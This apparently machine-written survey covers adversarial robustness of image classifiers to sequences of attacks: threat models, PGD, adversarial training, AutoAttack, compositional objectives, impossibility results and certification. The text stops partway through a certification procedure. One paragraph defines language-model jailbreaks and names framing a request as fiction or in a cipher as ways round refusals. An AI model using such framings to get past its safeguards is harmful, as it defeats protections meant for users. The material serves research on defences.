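# Robustness to Sequences of Adversarial Attacks: Training Objectives and Benchmarks

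## Adversarial attacks, defences and the ways attacks can be combined

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes its output wrong. Robustness is the model's ability to give the right output despite such changes. Most research on robustness tests one kind of change at a time, such as faint noise in the pixels of a photograph or a small rotation. But an attacker can also rotate the photograph, shift its colours and then add noise, and a classifier that handles each change alone may fail on the sequence. Researchers have studied such sequences mostly on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Work from 2024 to 2026 extends this research to language models.

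### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is the altered input. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a well-known case in which a classifier recognises a photograph of a panda but outputs "gibbon" after someone adds a faint layer of noise. A person would still see a panda. The attacker calculates the noise, which looks random, from the classifier's response to each pixel.

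A threat model specifies what the attacker may change and by how much. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a real gibbon, and labelling that "gibbon" would not be a fault in the classifier. The usual limits are small enough that the correct label stays the same. A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

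The most common threat model for images is the L-infinity ball with radius 8/255. Each pixel consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and the attacker may change every one of them by up to 8. The radius is a fraction because researchers rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten categories, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so the attacker can change 3,072 numbers at once. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, the usual radius is 4/255.

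Many harmless-looking changes fall outside this ball. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker brighten or darken a picture by up to 0.2 on the rescaled range, which is 51 steps out of 255 and more than six times the L-infinity limit. The picture remains clearly recognisable. The attacker can also rotate it by up to 10 degrees, shift its hue by any amount, and change its saturation and contrast by up to 30%. These changes are called semantic perturbations, and each is controlled by one parameter for the whole picture, whereas pixel noise has thousands of parameters.

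### Projected gradient descent

Within a threat model the attacker still has to find a change that works. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier's output matches the correct label, and it repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For every pixel value, this shows whether raising the value would raise or lower the loss.
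2. Move every pixel value a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest edge of it.

With a step of 2, a value that starts at 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, but the third operation returns it to 108. The search often starts from a random point inside the ball and may run for ten steps or hundreds.

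In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how well PGD searches for adversarial examples by running it from 100,000 random starting points around individual pictures. The runs ended at different points but reached very similar losses. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find examples with much higher loss than those PGD finds.

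PGD is less reliable when the gradients are uninformative. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a classifier so confident that nearly all its gradients rounded to zero. PGD relies on those gradients to find adversarial examples, so it mostly failed. Dividing the classifier's output scores by a constant made the attack work without changing any of the classifier's decisions. A failed attack is therefore not enough to show that a classifier is robust, because the search may have been poor.

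### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on the attacks. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of the training data, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss. $S$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the threat model allows. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the allowed change with the highest loss. In the outer problem, the defender chooses weights that minimise the average of this worst-case loss over the data.

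In practice, for each batch of training pictures, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights as usual on the altered pictures with their correct labels. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, supports solving the inner problem first and then updating the weights at its solution. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that the theorem strictly applies only to an exact solution, which PGD does not find. The method still works well, at least against the kind of attack used in training.

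Min-max adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared publicly catalogued robust classifiers with normally trained networks of the same or a closely related design. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers trained to be robust at radius 8/255 were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. Min-max training also doesn't guarantee robustness to changes outside the allowed set $S$. Training against a sequence of attacks uses the same min-max form, with the whole ordered sequence inside the inner maximum.

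### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Two scores with different denominators recur in this literature. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that a classifier gets right under attack. For classifiers, attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack that the classifier gets wrong under attack.

Suppose a classifier gets 870 of 1,000 test pictures right before an attack, and the attack makes it misclassify 378 of those. It still gets 492 of the 1,000 right, so its robust accuracy is 49.2%. The ASR is 378 out of 870, or 43.4%. Hsiung and colleagues measured these proportions on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with the L-infinity method above.

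Robust accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) can rank models in opposite orders. Hsiung and colleagues also tested two classifiers trained against attacks bounded by a measure of visual similarity. The first had 82.4% accuracy on clean pictures, and under attack its robust accuracy was 30.2% and its ASR was 63.4%. The second had 71.6% accuracy on clean pictures, with a robust accuracy of 28.8% and an ASR of 59.8%. The first classifier has the better robust accuracy but the worse ASR, because it had more correct answers to lose. Comparing ASRs without the clean accuracies can therefore mislead.

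A jailbreak is a way of wording or formatting a request so that a language model answers what it would otherwise refuse. For example, a person might set the request in a fictional scene or write it in a cipher. For language models, attack success rate (ASR) means the share of harmful requests that the model answers when the attack is used.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Since a weak search makes a classifier look stronger than it is, Croce and Hein assembled a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision. Square Attack tries random modifications without using gradients and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. If any of the four finds an adversarial example for a picture, the classifier is counted as failing on that picture.

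One classifier tested with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, had a published robust accuracy of 58.6%. PGD with the ordinary loss gave 59.1%, which would have seemed to confirm that figure, and Square Attack gave 64.2%. The other two attacks gave 33.6% and 31.2%. Together, the four reduced accuracy to 29.4%, lower than any of them alone, because they succeeded on partly different images. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of the 49 models tested, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them.

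*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, with more than 120 evaluations. Each track fixes one dataset and one threat model. The organisers rerun the evaluation and also list results from any outside attack that lowers accuracy more than AutoAttack does. They exclude some designs, such as classifiers with random components, because these tend to make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust. The measured robust accuracy is still only an upper bound on the exact value, which is generally intractable to compute, and a better attack could lower the measured figure.

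Bunzel counted 186 robust classifiers on four RobustBench tracks, 98 of them on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. The most robust of those 98, a very large network called MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, reaches 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, though *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different network of the same design in first place. In 2020, Croce and Hein measured 44.04% for the original model of Mądry and colleagues, so progress on this one threat model has been large. The test has hardly changed, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses the 8/255 limit and AutoAttack. But a score for pixel noise does not directly measure robustness to rotations or colour shifts, and Hsiung and colleagues found only a weak correlation between AutoAttack rankings and rankings under sequences of attacks.

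### Four meanings of "multiple attacks"

Croce and colleagues describe AutoAttack's four attacks as running sequentially, a word that can mislead. The attacks do run one after another, but each works on images that the previous ones failed to break, and none builds on an image that another has altered. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) distinguishes this kind of ensemble from a 2021 method by Mao and colleagues, which joins attacks "in a serial connection".

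The ways of combining attacks are easier to distinguish with an example that uses one photograph of a ship and two attacks, a rotation of up to 10 degrees and noise with an L-infinity norm of up to 8/255.

In a **union** attack, the attacker picks one attack from the list. The classifier sees a ship that is either rotated or noisy, but not both. It has union robustness on this photograph if it gives the right label for every allowed rotation and for every allowed noise pattern. The attacker can choose a different attack for each photograph, such as rotating the ship but adding noise to a truck. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, and Maini and colleagues both trained classifiers to resist this attacker. AutoAttack also counts the classifier as failing if any one attack succeeds, but its attacks are different search methods for the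 same type of change.

**Addition.** The attacker calculates two changes from the original photograph and adds them together. The rotation change is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the tilted and upright ship images, and the noise is a pattern calculated for the upright ship. Order doesn't matter because the sum is the same either way. Tramèr and Boneh studied a related attacker who combines two types of change but must split one budget between them. An even split would allow 5 degrees of rotation and noise of 4/255.

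**Attacks over time.** A model can face different attacks at different times, with each picture still receiving only one. This can happen during training, when one batch contains rotated ships and the next contains noisy ones, or after release. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who has deployed a classifier trained against noise when a research group publishes a rotation attack. The developer must update the classifier quickly without losing its robustness to noise. Dai and colleagues call this an "attack sequence", but they score the classifier on the union of all attacks known so far.

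In **composition**, the attacker applies one attack to the output of the other. For example, they rotate the image of the ship, calculate noise for the rotated image, and add it. They can use the full range of both attacks. Reversing the order produces a different image, because the rotation then turns the noise along with the ship and blends neighbouring pixels. The attacker therefore chooses the order of the attacks as well as the strength of each. Two attacks have two possible orders, and six have 720. A classifier has compositional robustness if it stays correct whatever the attacker chooses.

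The rest of this discussion focuses on composition and uses the other three for comparison. Figures from Hsiung and colleagues for the CIFAR-10 classifier with 87.0% clean accuracy show how composition differs from union robustness. Of the pictures the classifier initially got right, it got 19.3% wrong under hue shifts alone, 9.3% under rotations alone, and 38.6% under PGD noise alone. An attacker limited to one of these attacks per picture could break at most 67.2%, the total if no picture fell to more than one attack. The three attacks in sequence broke 78.4%, so at least 11% of the pictures stayed correct under each attack alone but failed under the combination. Weak searches in the single-attack tests could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it, because using AutoAttack's stronger figure for noise, 43.4%, raises the sum only to 72.0%.

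## The objective: training against the worst sequence of attacks

Hsiung and colleagues turned compositional robustness into a min-max training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{x'\in \mathcal{B}(x;\,\Omega;\,E)} L(F_\theta(x'),\, y)\right]$$

As before, $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of the data, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss. $F_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, which turns a picture into one score per category. The remaining symbols describe the attacker:

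- $\Omega = \{A_1, \dots, A_n\}$ is the list of component attacks. $A_k(x;\delta_k)$ is the picture that results from applying attack $k$ to $x$ with strength $\delta_k$.
- $E$ is the list of allowed intervals. For attack $k$ the interval is $\epsilon_k = [\alpha_k, \beta_k]$, and $\delta_k$ must lie inside it.
- $\mathcal{B}(x;\Omega;E)$ is the set of all pictures $x'$ that the attacker can make from $x$ by applying each attack once, in any order, at allowed strengths.

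A permutation $\pi$ records the order, with $\pi(1)$ the number of the attack that comes first. A composed example is then

$$x' = A_{\pi(n)}(\cdots A_{\pi(2)}(A_{\pi(1)}(x;\,\delta_{\pi(1)});\,\delta_{\pi(2)})\cdots;\,\delta_{\pi(n)}),$$

which reads from the inside out. The inner maximum runs over $\pi$ and all the strengths $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ together.

Each attack appears exactly once, so the attacker cannot brighten a picture twice to get past the limit. The attacker can leave an attack out, though, by choosing a strength that changes nothing. All six intervals contain such a value:

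| Component | Effect of $\delta$ | Allowed $\delta$ | $\delta$ with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | adds an angle to every pixel's hue | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ | 0 |
| Saturation | multiplies every pixel's saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1 |
| Rotation | turns the picture | −10° to 10° | 0° |
| Brightness | adds to every pixel value | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 |
| Contrast | multiplies every pixel value | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1 |
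| L-infinity noise | adds a separate number to each pixel value | ±8/255 (±4/255 on ImageNet) | 0 everywhere |

The same inner maximum can also be used with other losses. Hsiung and colleagues wrote a second version based on TRADES, an earlier training method. This version adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture to a second term, weighted by $\beta$, that measures how much the classifier's output differs between the unaltered picture and the worst composed one. They used the first version for their main models.

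### The average and worst-single objectives

Two older objectives also cover a list of attacks, but they apply only one attack to each copy of a picture. The average objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\, \max_{\delta_k\in\epsilon_k} L(F_\theta(A_k(x;\delta_k)),\, y)\right]$$

and the worst-single objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{k}\, \max_{\delta_k\in\epsilon_k} L(F_\theta(A_k(x;\delta_k)),\, y)\right].$$

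Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers with both and called them the "avg" and "max" strategies.

Under the average objective, a classifier can make up for weakness against one attack with strength against the others. That is reasonable if attacks occur at fixed rates, whatever the classifier's weaknesses. For this situation, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) defines an expected error that weights each attack by how often it occurs. But a real attacker will prefer whichever attack works, so Tramèr and Boneh consider the average a poor measure of security. The worst-single objective requires union robustness, so strength against one attack cannot make up for weakness against another.

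Suppose a classifier gets 100 pictures right. Rotation makes it fail on 10 of them and noise on 40, with 5 pictures in both groups. The average error rate over the two attacks is 25%. An attacker who must use the same attack on every picture would choose noise and cause a 40% error rate. An attacker who can choose separately for each picture would cause 45%. Rotation followed by noise also causes at least 45%, but the single-attack results don't determine how much more.

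The choice between the two older objectives can make only a small difference. In their work on attacks that appear over time, Dai and colleagues trained classifiers with each objective against noise with a limit on its total size and against StAdv, which moves pixels slightly out of place. The classifier trained on the average got 77.7% right under the noise and 74.3% under StAdv, with a union accuracy of 73.7%. The classifier trained with the worst-single objective got 76.9% and 77.6%, with a union accuracy of 75.6%. The worst-single objective evened out the two robustness levels, as it should, but raised union accuracy by only about two points. Neither classifier had trained on L-infinity noise, and under it they got 7.6% and 4.9% right, respectively.

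More recent methods mostly aim to reduce the computation these objectives require or to make training more stable. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) covers 21 attacks and saves time by running only one at each training step. Each adversarial example still comes from a single attack on an unaltered image.

The compositional objective covers far more pictures than the average or worst-single objective. If an attacker uses only the five semantic perturbations and tries 11 strengths for each, including the one with no effect, single attacks give 51 settings (the unaltered picture plus ten per attack). Combining the attacks freely gives $11^5$, or 161,051, settings for each order. The single-attack settings lie along five lines through the unaltered picture, while the combinations fill the space between them. The average and worst-single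 objectives never train the classifier on pictures from that space.

### Why the order matters

Take a single pixel value of 0.9 on the scale from 0 to 1. The contrast attack multiplies it and the brightness attack adds to it. Each attack then clips the result, which means moving anything above 1 down to 1 and anything below 0 up to 0. With a contrast factor of 0.7 and a brightness change of +0.2, the two orders give:

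- **Contrast first:** 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and 0.63 + 0.2 = 0.83.
- **Brightness first:** 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, clipped to 1.0, and 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.70.

The results differ by 0.13, or 33 steps out of 255, about four times the L-infinity limit. Clipping accounts for 0.07 of this. The other 0.06 arises because a contrast change applied second also shrinks the added brightness. For a contrast factor $c$ and a brightness change $b$, applying contrast first gives $cx + b$, while applying brightness first gives $c(x+b) = cx + cb$.

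The attacker cannot always make up for a change in order by choosing other strengths. At a contrast factor of 0.7, brightness can raise the final value by up to 0.2 if applied last, but only by up to 0.14 if applied first. At a factor of 1.3, brightness can raise it by up to 0.2 if applied last and 0.26 if applied first. Each order can therefore produce pictures that the other cannot, so an attacker who wants the worst case has to consider both.

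Noise interacts with contrast in the same way. The noise limit of 8/255 is about 0.031. A contrast change applied after the noise rescales it along with the rest of the picture, to 0.022 at a factor of 0.7 or 0.041 at a factor of 1.3. Noise added last stays at 0.031.

Adding noise last lets the attacker calculate it for the exact picture that the classifier will receive, although a later contrast change can enlarge noise that is added first. Hsiung and colleagues tried both orders on an ImageNet classifier trained with L-infinity noise. Contrast followed by noise had an attack success rate (ASR) of 58.2%, against 48.8% for noise followed by contrast. For hue and noise, the ASR was 72.3% with hue first and 64.6% with noise first. Their search method, Comp-PGD, tunes one component at a time, so it calculates noise that comes first without accounting for the change that follows. A search that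 tuned both together might narrow the gap.

There are $n!$ possible orders for $n$ components, or 720 for six. With ten gradient steps per component, trying all 720 would take 43,200 steps for each picture. Hue and saturation are separate coordinates of a colour, so swapping them when they are adjacent in the sequence changes nothing, but this still leaves up to 600 different orders. CAA, the attack of Hsiung and colleagues, instead uses a learned schedule and tries at most five orders.

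### Why compositional robustness cannot exceed union robustness

If every interval includes a strength with no effect, then a classifier's compositional robustness is at most equal to its union robustness. The proof is short. Let $e_k$ be the strength at which attack $k$ does nothing, so that $A_k(x;e_k) = x$ for every picture $x$. Take any single attack $j$ at any allowed strength $\delta_j$, and build a sequence in which every other component has strength $e_k$. Whatever the order, the other components leave the picture as it was, and the sequence produces exactly $A_j(x;\delta_j)$. Every picture that a single attack can produce is therefore also in $\mathcal{B}(x;\Omega;E)$. The maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so for every picture and every set of weights

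$$\max_{j}\,\max_{\delta_j\in\epsilon_j} L(F_\theta(A_j(x;\delta_j)),\, y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in\mathcal{B}(x;\,\Omega;\,E)} L(F_\theta(x'),\, y).$$

Now let $L$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Averaging over the data turns the inequality into one about accuracy:

$$\text{compositional} \;\le\; \text{union} \;\le\; \text{worst single attack} \;\le\; \text{average over single attacks}.$$

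By the same reasoning, adding a component to the list can never make a classifier more robust. Hsiung and colleagues' measurements on the L-infinity-trained ImageNet classifier fit this. Hue alone had an ASR of 39.9%, and adding saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise in turn raised it to 45.8%, 65.0%, 76.9%, 85.6% and 95.5%.

Published figures can nevertheless show higher accuracy under a sequence of attacks than under one attack from that sequence. Hsiung and colleagues tested a classifier trained with GAT, their method of training on composed examples, on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits. Its robust accuracy was 48.7% under a sequence of hue, saturation and noise, but 38.2% under AutoAttack, which used noise alone. The sequence could have used the noise that AutoAttack found and left hue and saturation unchanged, so the true figure for the sequence is at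 most 38.2%. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where a GAT classifier had a robust accuracy of 43.5% under the sequence and 41.9% under AutoAttack.

This happens because the searches for noise differ in strength. To save time, Hsiung and colleagues used ordinary PGD for the noise inside the sequence, and PGD alone left the SVHN classifier with 54.1%. The sequence lowered that figure, but less than a stronger search for noise did. A tester can prevent such reversals by counting a picture as robust only if it survives both the composed attack and the best available attack of each single type.

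Training has the same weakness, because an imperfect search underestimates the worst-case loss and the weights are then trained to minimise that underestimate. GAT also uses one attack order for all the images in a batch, whereas the objective uses the worst order for each image.

The inequality does not cover combinations that a tester fixes in advance, because two fixed changes can partly cancel each other. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that control simulated robot arms, uses fixed combinations. It reports the "weakest-single gap", which is the success rate under a combination minus the success rate under its most harmful component alone. Five models succeeded in 69.6% to 99.2% of attempts under four single changes, but in only 9.2% to 12.9% under three combinations of them. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the five, succeeded in 69.6% and 94.2% of attempts under two of the changes.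 If the failures were independent, it would succeed about 66% of the time under both changes together, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. However, the benchmark has only eight test tasks, and all five models succeeded in about one attempt in eight under the combinations. Combinations that made seven of the tasks almost impossible would produce similar results.

### Does the label survive the sequence?

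With pictures, the corresponding worry is that the attack changes what the picture shows. The compositional objective keeps the original label $y$ for every picture in $\mathcal{B}(x;\Omega;E)$ and counts any other answer as an error. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses $\mathcal{O}(x)$ for the true label of a picture, in practice the one that people would give it, with an extra value for pictures that people cannot label. In this notation, the compositional objective assumes that $\mathcal{O}(x') = y$ for every $x'$ that the attacker can reach.

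Checking each component attack separately is not enough to establish robustness to the sequence. Brightening an image by 0.2 turns every pixel value above 0.8 pure white, and raising the contrast by 30% does the same to every value above 0.77. Brightening first and then raising the contrast turns every value above 0.57 white, so a pale bird against a bright sky might stay visible after either change alone but disappear after both.

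The assumption can fail even for a single attack. Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits by hand, within an L-infinity limit of 0.4, and made people see a different digit in 88% of cases. They tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy under all changes within that limit, and it agreed with people on only 12% of the altered digits. The guarantee held, but it covered changes that should have changed the classifier's output. A limit of 0.4 is almost 13 times the usual 8/255, so the result does not show that ordinary pixel noise changes labels. Composed changes are larger than such noise. For example, lowering the contrast by 30% and then the brightness by 0.2 changes a white pixel by 0.5, although it changes every pixel by the same formula and so preserves most shapes.

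There is no general formula for a safe limit either. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a distance measure that always ranks same-label pictures as closer than different-label ones is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Researchers therefore have to choose the intervals by judgement.

The hardest interval to defend is the one for hue. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the basic attack, which treats hue as a position on a circle and moves every pixel the same distance around it. The light and dark parts of the picture stay in place, so shapes don't change. But the interval from $-\pi$ to $\pi$ covers the entire circle, so the attacker can turn a red object green or blue. This seems mostly harmless for CIFAR-10, because its categories are kinds of vehicle and animal, which don't depend on color.

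Colour is better evidence in some tasks than in others. *LucidPPN* (2024) found that colour helped a classifier tell bird species apart but not car models, since the same model comes in many colours. Random hue shifts cut the score of one existing bird classifier by more than 37%. In *The Confusion is Real* (2026), recolouring three photographs of autumn maples green changed a classifier's answer from maple to oak for two of them. This is a small sample, but a person might also hesitate over the green versions.

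Whether such an answer is a mistake depends on what the label means. Recolouring can change the correct label if it describes what someone can tell from the picture, but not if it identifies the tree that was photographed. Colour is one of the main signs of ripeness in fruit, for example, according to the survey *Fruit Ripeness Classification* (2022), and a hue shift can turn a green tomato red. "Ripe" is then the correct answer for the altered picture, but the objective would count it as an error and train the classifier to ignore colour.

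The effect of hue attacks across datasets is at least consistent with this concern. In the tests by Hsiung and colleagues, a hue shift alone fooled normally trained classifiers on 2.4% of the initially correct pictures in SVHN, where colour is irrelevant to which digit is shown. The rate was 14.4% or 19.7% on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and 34.3% on ImageNet. ImageNet includes many species of bird and kinds of fruit, so some of those failures may be pictures in which the hue shift changed real evidence of the category. But ImageNet also has 1,000 categories, which makes any alteration more likely to change the classifier's answer, and the ASR alone cannot separate the two causes.

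One remedy is to narrow the hue interval for tasks in which colour matters. Another is to measure how much each combination changes the picture. *TESTNAV* (2026) does this with four types of change at six levels each, or 1,296 combinations. It scores each combination for fidelity to the original and for the model's robustness, and keeps those that no other combination beats on both. The selection depends on the fidelity measure. On one image benchmark, a measure of local structure (SSIM) and a measure based on a neural network's features (KID) each yielded 27 combinations, but the SSIM set had more with one or two changes and the KID set had more with three.

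## What can be proved about combined attacks

Two kinds of proof go beyond what attack experiments can show. Impossibility results show that, for certain kinds of data, no classifier can resist two attacks at once. Certificates prove that no change within stated ranges alters a particular trained classifier's answer for a particular picture.

### Mutually exclusive perturbations

Tramèr and Boneh proved an impossibility result for a deliberately simple kind of data. There are two equally likely labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each input consists of $d+1$ numbers, called features:

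$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$$

The first feature is a strong clue because it usually equals the label, while the others are weak clues. With $\alpha = 2$ and 10,000 weak features, each weak feature has a mean of +0.02 or −0.02, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1. Each is almost useless alone, but the sign of their sum gives the right label about 98% of the time.

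A classifier that relies on $x_0$ alone resists L-infinity noise smaller than 1, which cannot change the sign of $x_0$. But an L1 attacker, who is limited only in the total size of all changes, can apply the whole budget to one feature, and a budget of 2 is enough to flip $x_0$. A classifier that relies on the sum of the weak features resists this L1 attack, because a budget of 2 hardly moves a sum that is typically around 200. It is vulnerable to L-infinity noise of $2\eta$, here 0.04, which makes every weak feature look as if it came from the other label.

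Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier faces this conflict, including an ensemble of two specialists. Consider an input whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features indicate −1. It may be a positive example whose weak features the L-infinity attacker has shifted, or a negative example whose strong feature the L1 attacker has flipped. The two cases have the same distribution, so a classifier cannot tell them apart, and it gains accuracy against one attack only by losing it against the other. Its average accuracy under the two attacks is therefore at most 50%, which it could reach by always answering +1. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. The 50% limit also applies to union and compositional robustness by the containment argument.

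The second theorem covers L-infinity noise and small rotations or shifts. The features now form a grid, $x_0$ varies around $y$, and the attacker can move $x_0$ to any of $N$ positions, which hides this strong feature among the weak ones. Any single classifier then has an average error across the two attacks of at least $1/2 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 49 positions. In this case, with $\alpha=2$ and at least 200 weak features, one classifier can keep its error below 10% under the noise and another can do so under the shifts, but any single classifier has an average error of roughly 42.5% or more.

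These theorems assume data with one strong clue and many independent weak ones, and attack budgets just large enough to reverse each kind. Natural images contain many overlapping clues, and Tramèr and Boneh point out that their distributions are much simpler than real data. They also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that got 65.7% of pictures right when the attacker could choose either noise of up to 4/255 or a rotation and shift. Guessing would score 10%, so the two attacks are not mutually exclusive on CIFAR-10 in the strict sense. People can also recognise a ship that is both tilted and grainy. There could still be a milder conflict, in which robustness to one attack reduces robustness to the other, but only experiments can measure it. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 work on 21 attacks, use "mutually exclusive" in this looser sense.

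### Splitting one budget between two attacks

Tramèr and Boneh call an attacker "affine" if it splits its budget between two attacks, using a fraction $\beta$ of the first attack's budget and $1-\beta$ of the second's. Whether splitting helps the attacker depends on which two attacks it combines.

Splitting the budget between two kinds of pixel noise does not help an attacker against a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the features and checks its sign. The largest change that each kind of noise can make to this sum is proportional to its budget. If the full budgets change the sum by at most $m_1$ and $m_2$, an attack that uses a fraction $\beta$ of the first budget and $1-\beta$ of the second changes it by at most $\beta m_1 + (1-\beta)m_2$, which never exceeds the larger of $m_1$ and $m_2$.

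The split attacks together form the convex hull of the two noise sets, the smallest set that contains both and every straight line between them. A linear classifier that is right on both sets is right on the whole hull. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-ℓP Attacks* (Wang, Li and Hero, 2024) restates an earlier theorem that gives the size of this hull. For L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the guaranteed radius is almost exactly $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$. With limits of 12 in L1 and 8/255 in L-infinity on CIFAR-10, that is 0.61, compared with only about 0.22 for the two sets alone. Modern image networks are only piecewise linear, so the guarantee carries over only where the hull stays inside one linear piece. Tramèr and Boneh describe a setting in which a non-linear classifier can resist L-infinity and L1 noise separately, but no classifier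 can resist the split attacks.

Splitting a budget between L-infinity noise and rotations or shifts does help the attacker. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for linear classifiers on their simple data, when all the weights are positive, the strong feature has the largest weight and the attacker has more than two positions to choose from. Intuitively, the most harmful of 24 positions is usually almost as harmful as the most harmful of 49, so the attacker can give up half the positions with little loss and use the other half of the budget for noise. An attacker who composes the two changes keeps both full budgets and can do at least as much damage. Compositional robustness is therefore strictly lower than union robustness in this setting, whereas the containment argument alone allows them to be equal.

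Tests on trained networks agree with the theory. Tramèr and Boneh attacked classifiers trained with the worst-single objective. Letting the attack split between noise and rotation-translation reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Splitting between L-infinity and L1 noise on CIFAR-10 reduced it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. The split attack tried random rotations and shifts, whereas the unsplit attack tried all of them on a grid, so a more thorough search might widen the first two gaps.

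### Certifying a rotation followed by a brightness change

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a proof of robustness succeeds. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Early methods for certifying robustness to semantic perturbations adapted tools built for pixel noise. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng et al., 2019) introduced Semantify-NN, which represents the perturbation as extra layers in front of the network. These layers take the strength of the perturbation, such as an angle, as input, so existing tools can compute which outputs are possible. Semantify-NN bounds each sine, cosine and maximum separately, and the looseness in these bounds accumulates. DeepG, also from 2019, gets tighter bounds by treating the whole rotation as one function of the angle.

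Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, took a different route, based on randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs an ordinary classifier on each and returns the most common answer. Changing the picture slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the vote can't change much. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certificates and real security, gives the usual radius for added pixel noise, which in simplified notation is

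$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning answer's share of the vote, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the function that converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 99% and 1%, $R$ is 1.16 in L2 distance. Brightening a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 moves it an L2 distance of 5.5, which is outside that radius.

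Li and colleagues solved this for brightness by including random brightness changes in the smoothing. Brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening once by 0.3, so an attacker's change only shifts the distribution of random changes. They call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter.

Rotation is not resolvable. Most pixels of a rotated picture correspond to points between the pixels of the original, so the computer fills them in with a weighted average of the four nearest values. This interpolation blurs the picture a little each time, so rotating by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different picture from rotating by 30 degrees once. Smoothing over random angles therefore does not give the guarantee that smoothing gives for brightness.

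Li and colleagues instead cover the range of angles with samples. To certify one picture against any rotation in a range followed by any brightness change of up to $b_0$, they proceed as follows:

1. Rotate the picture to many evenly spaced angles. On CIFAR-10 they used 556.
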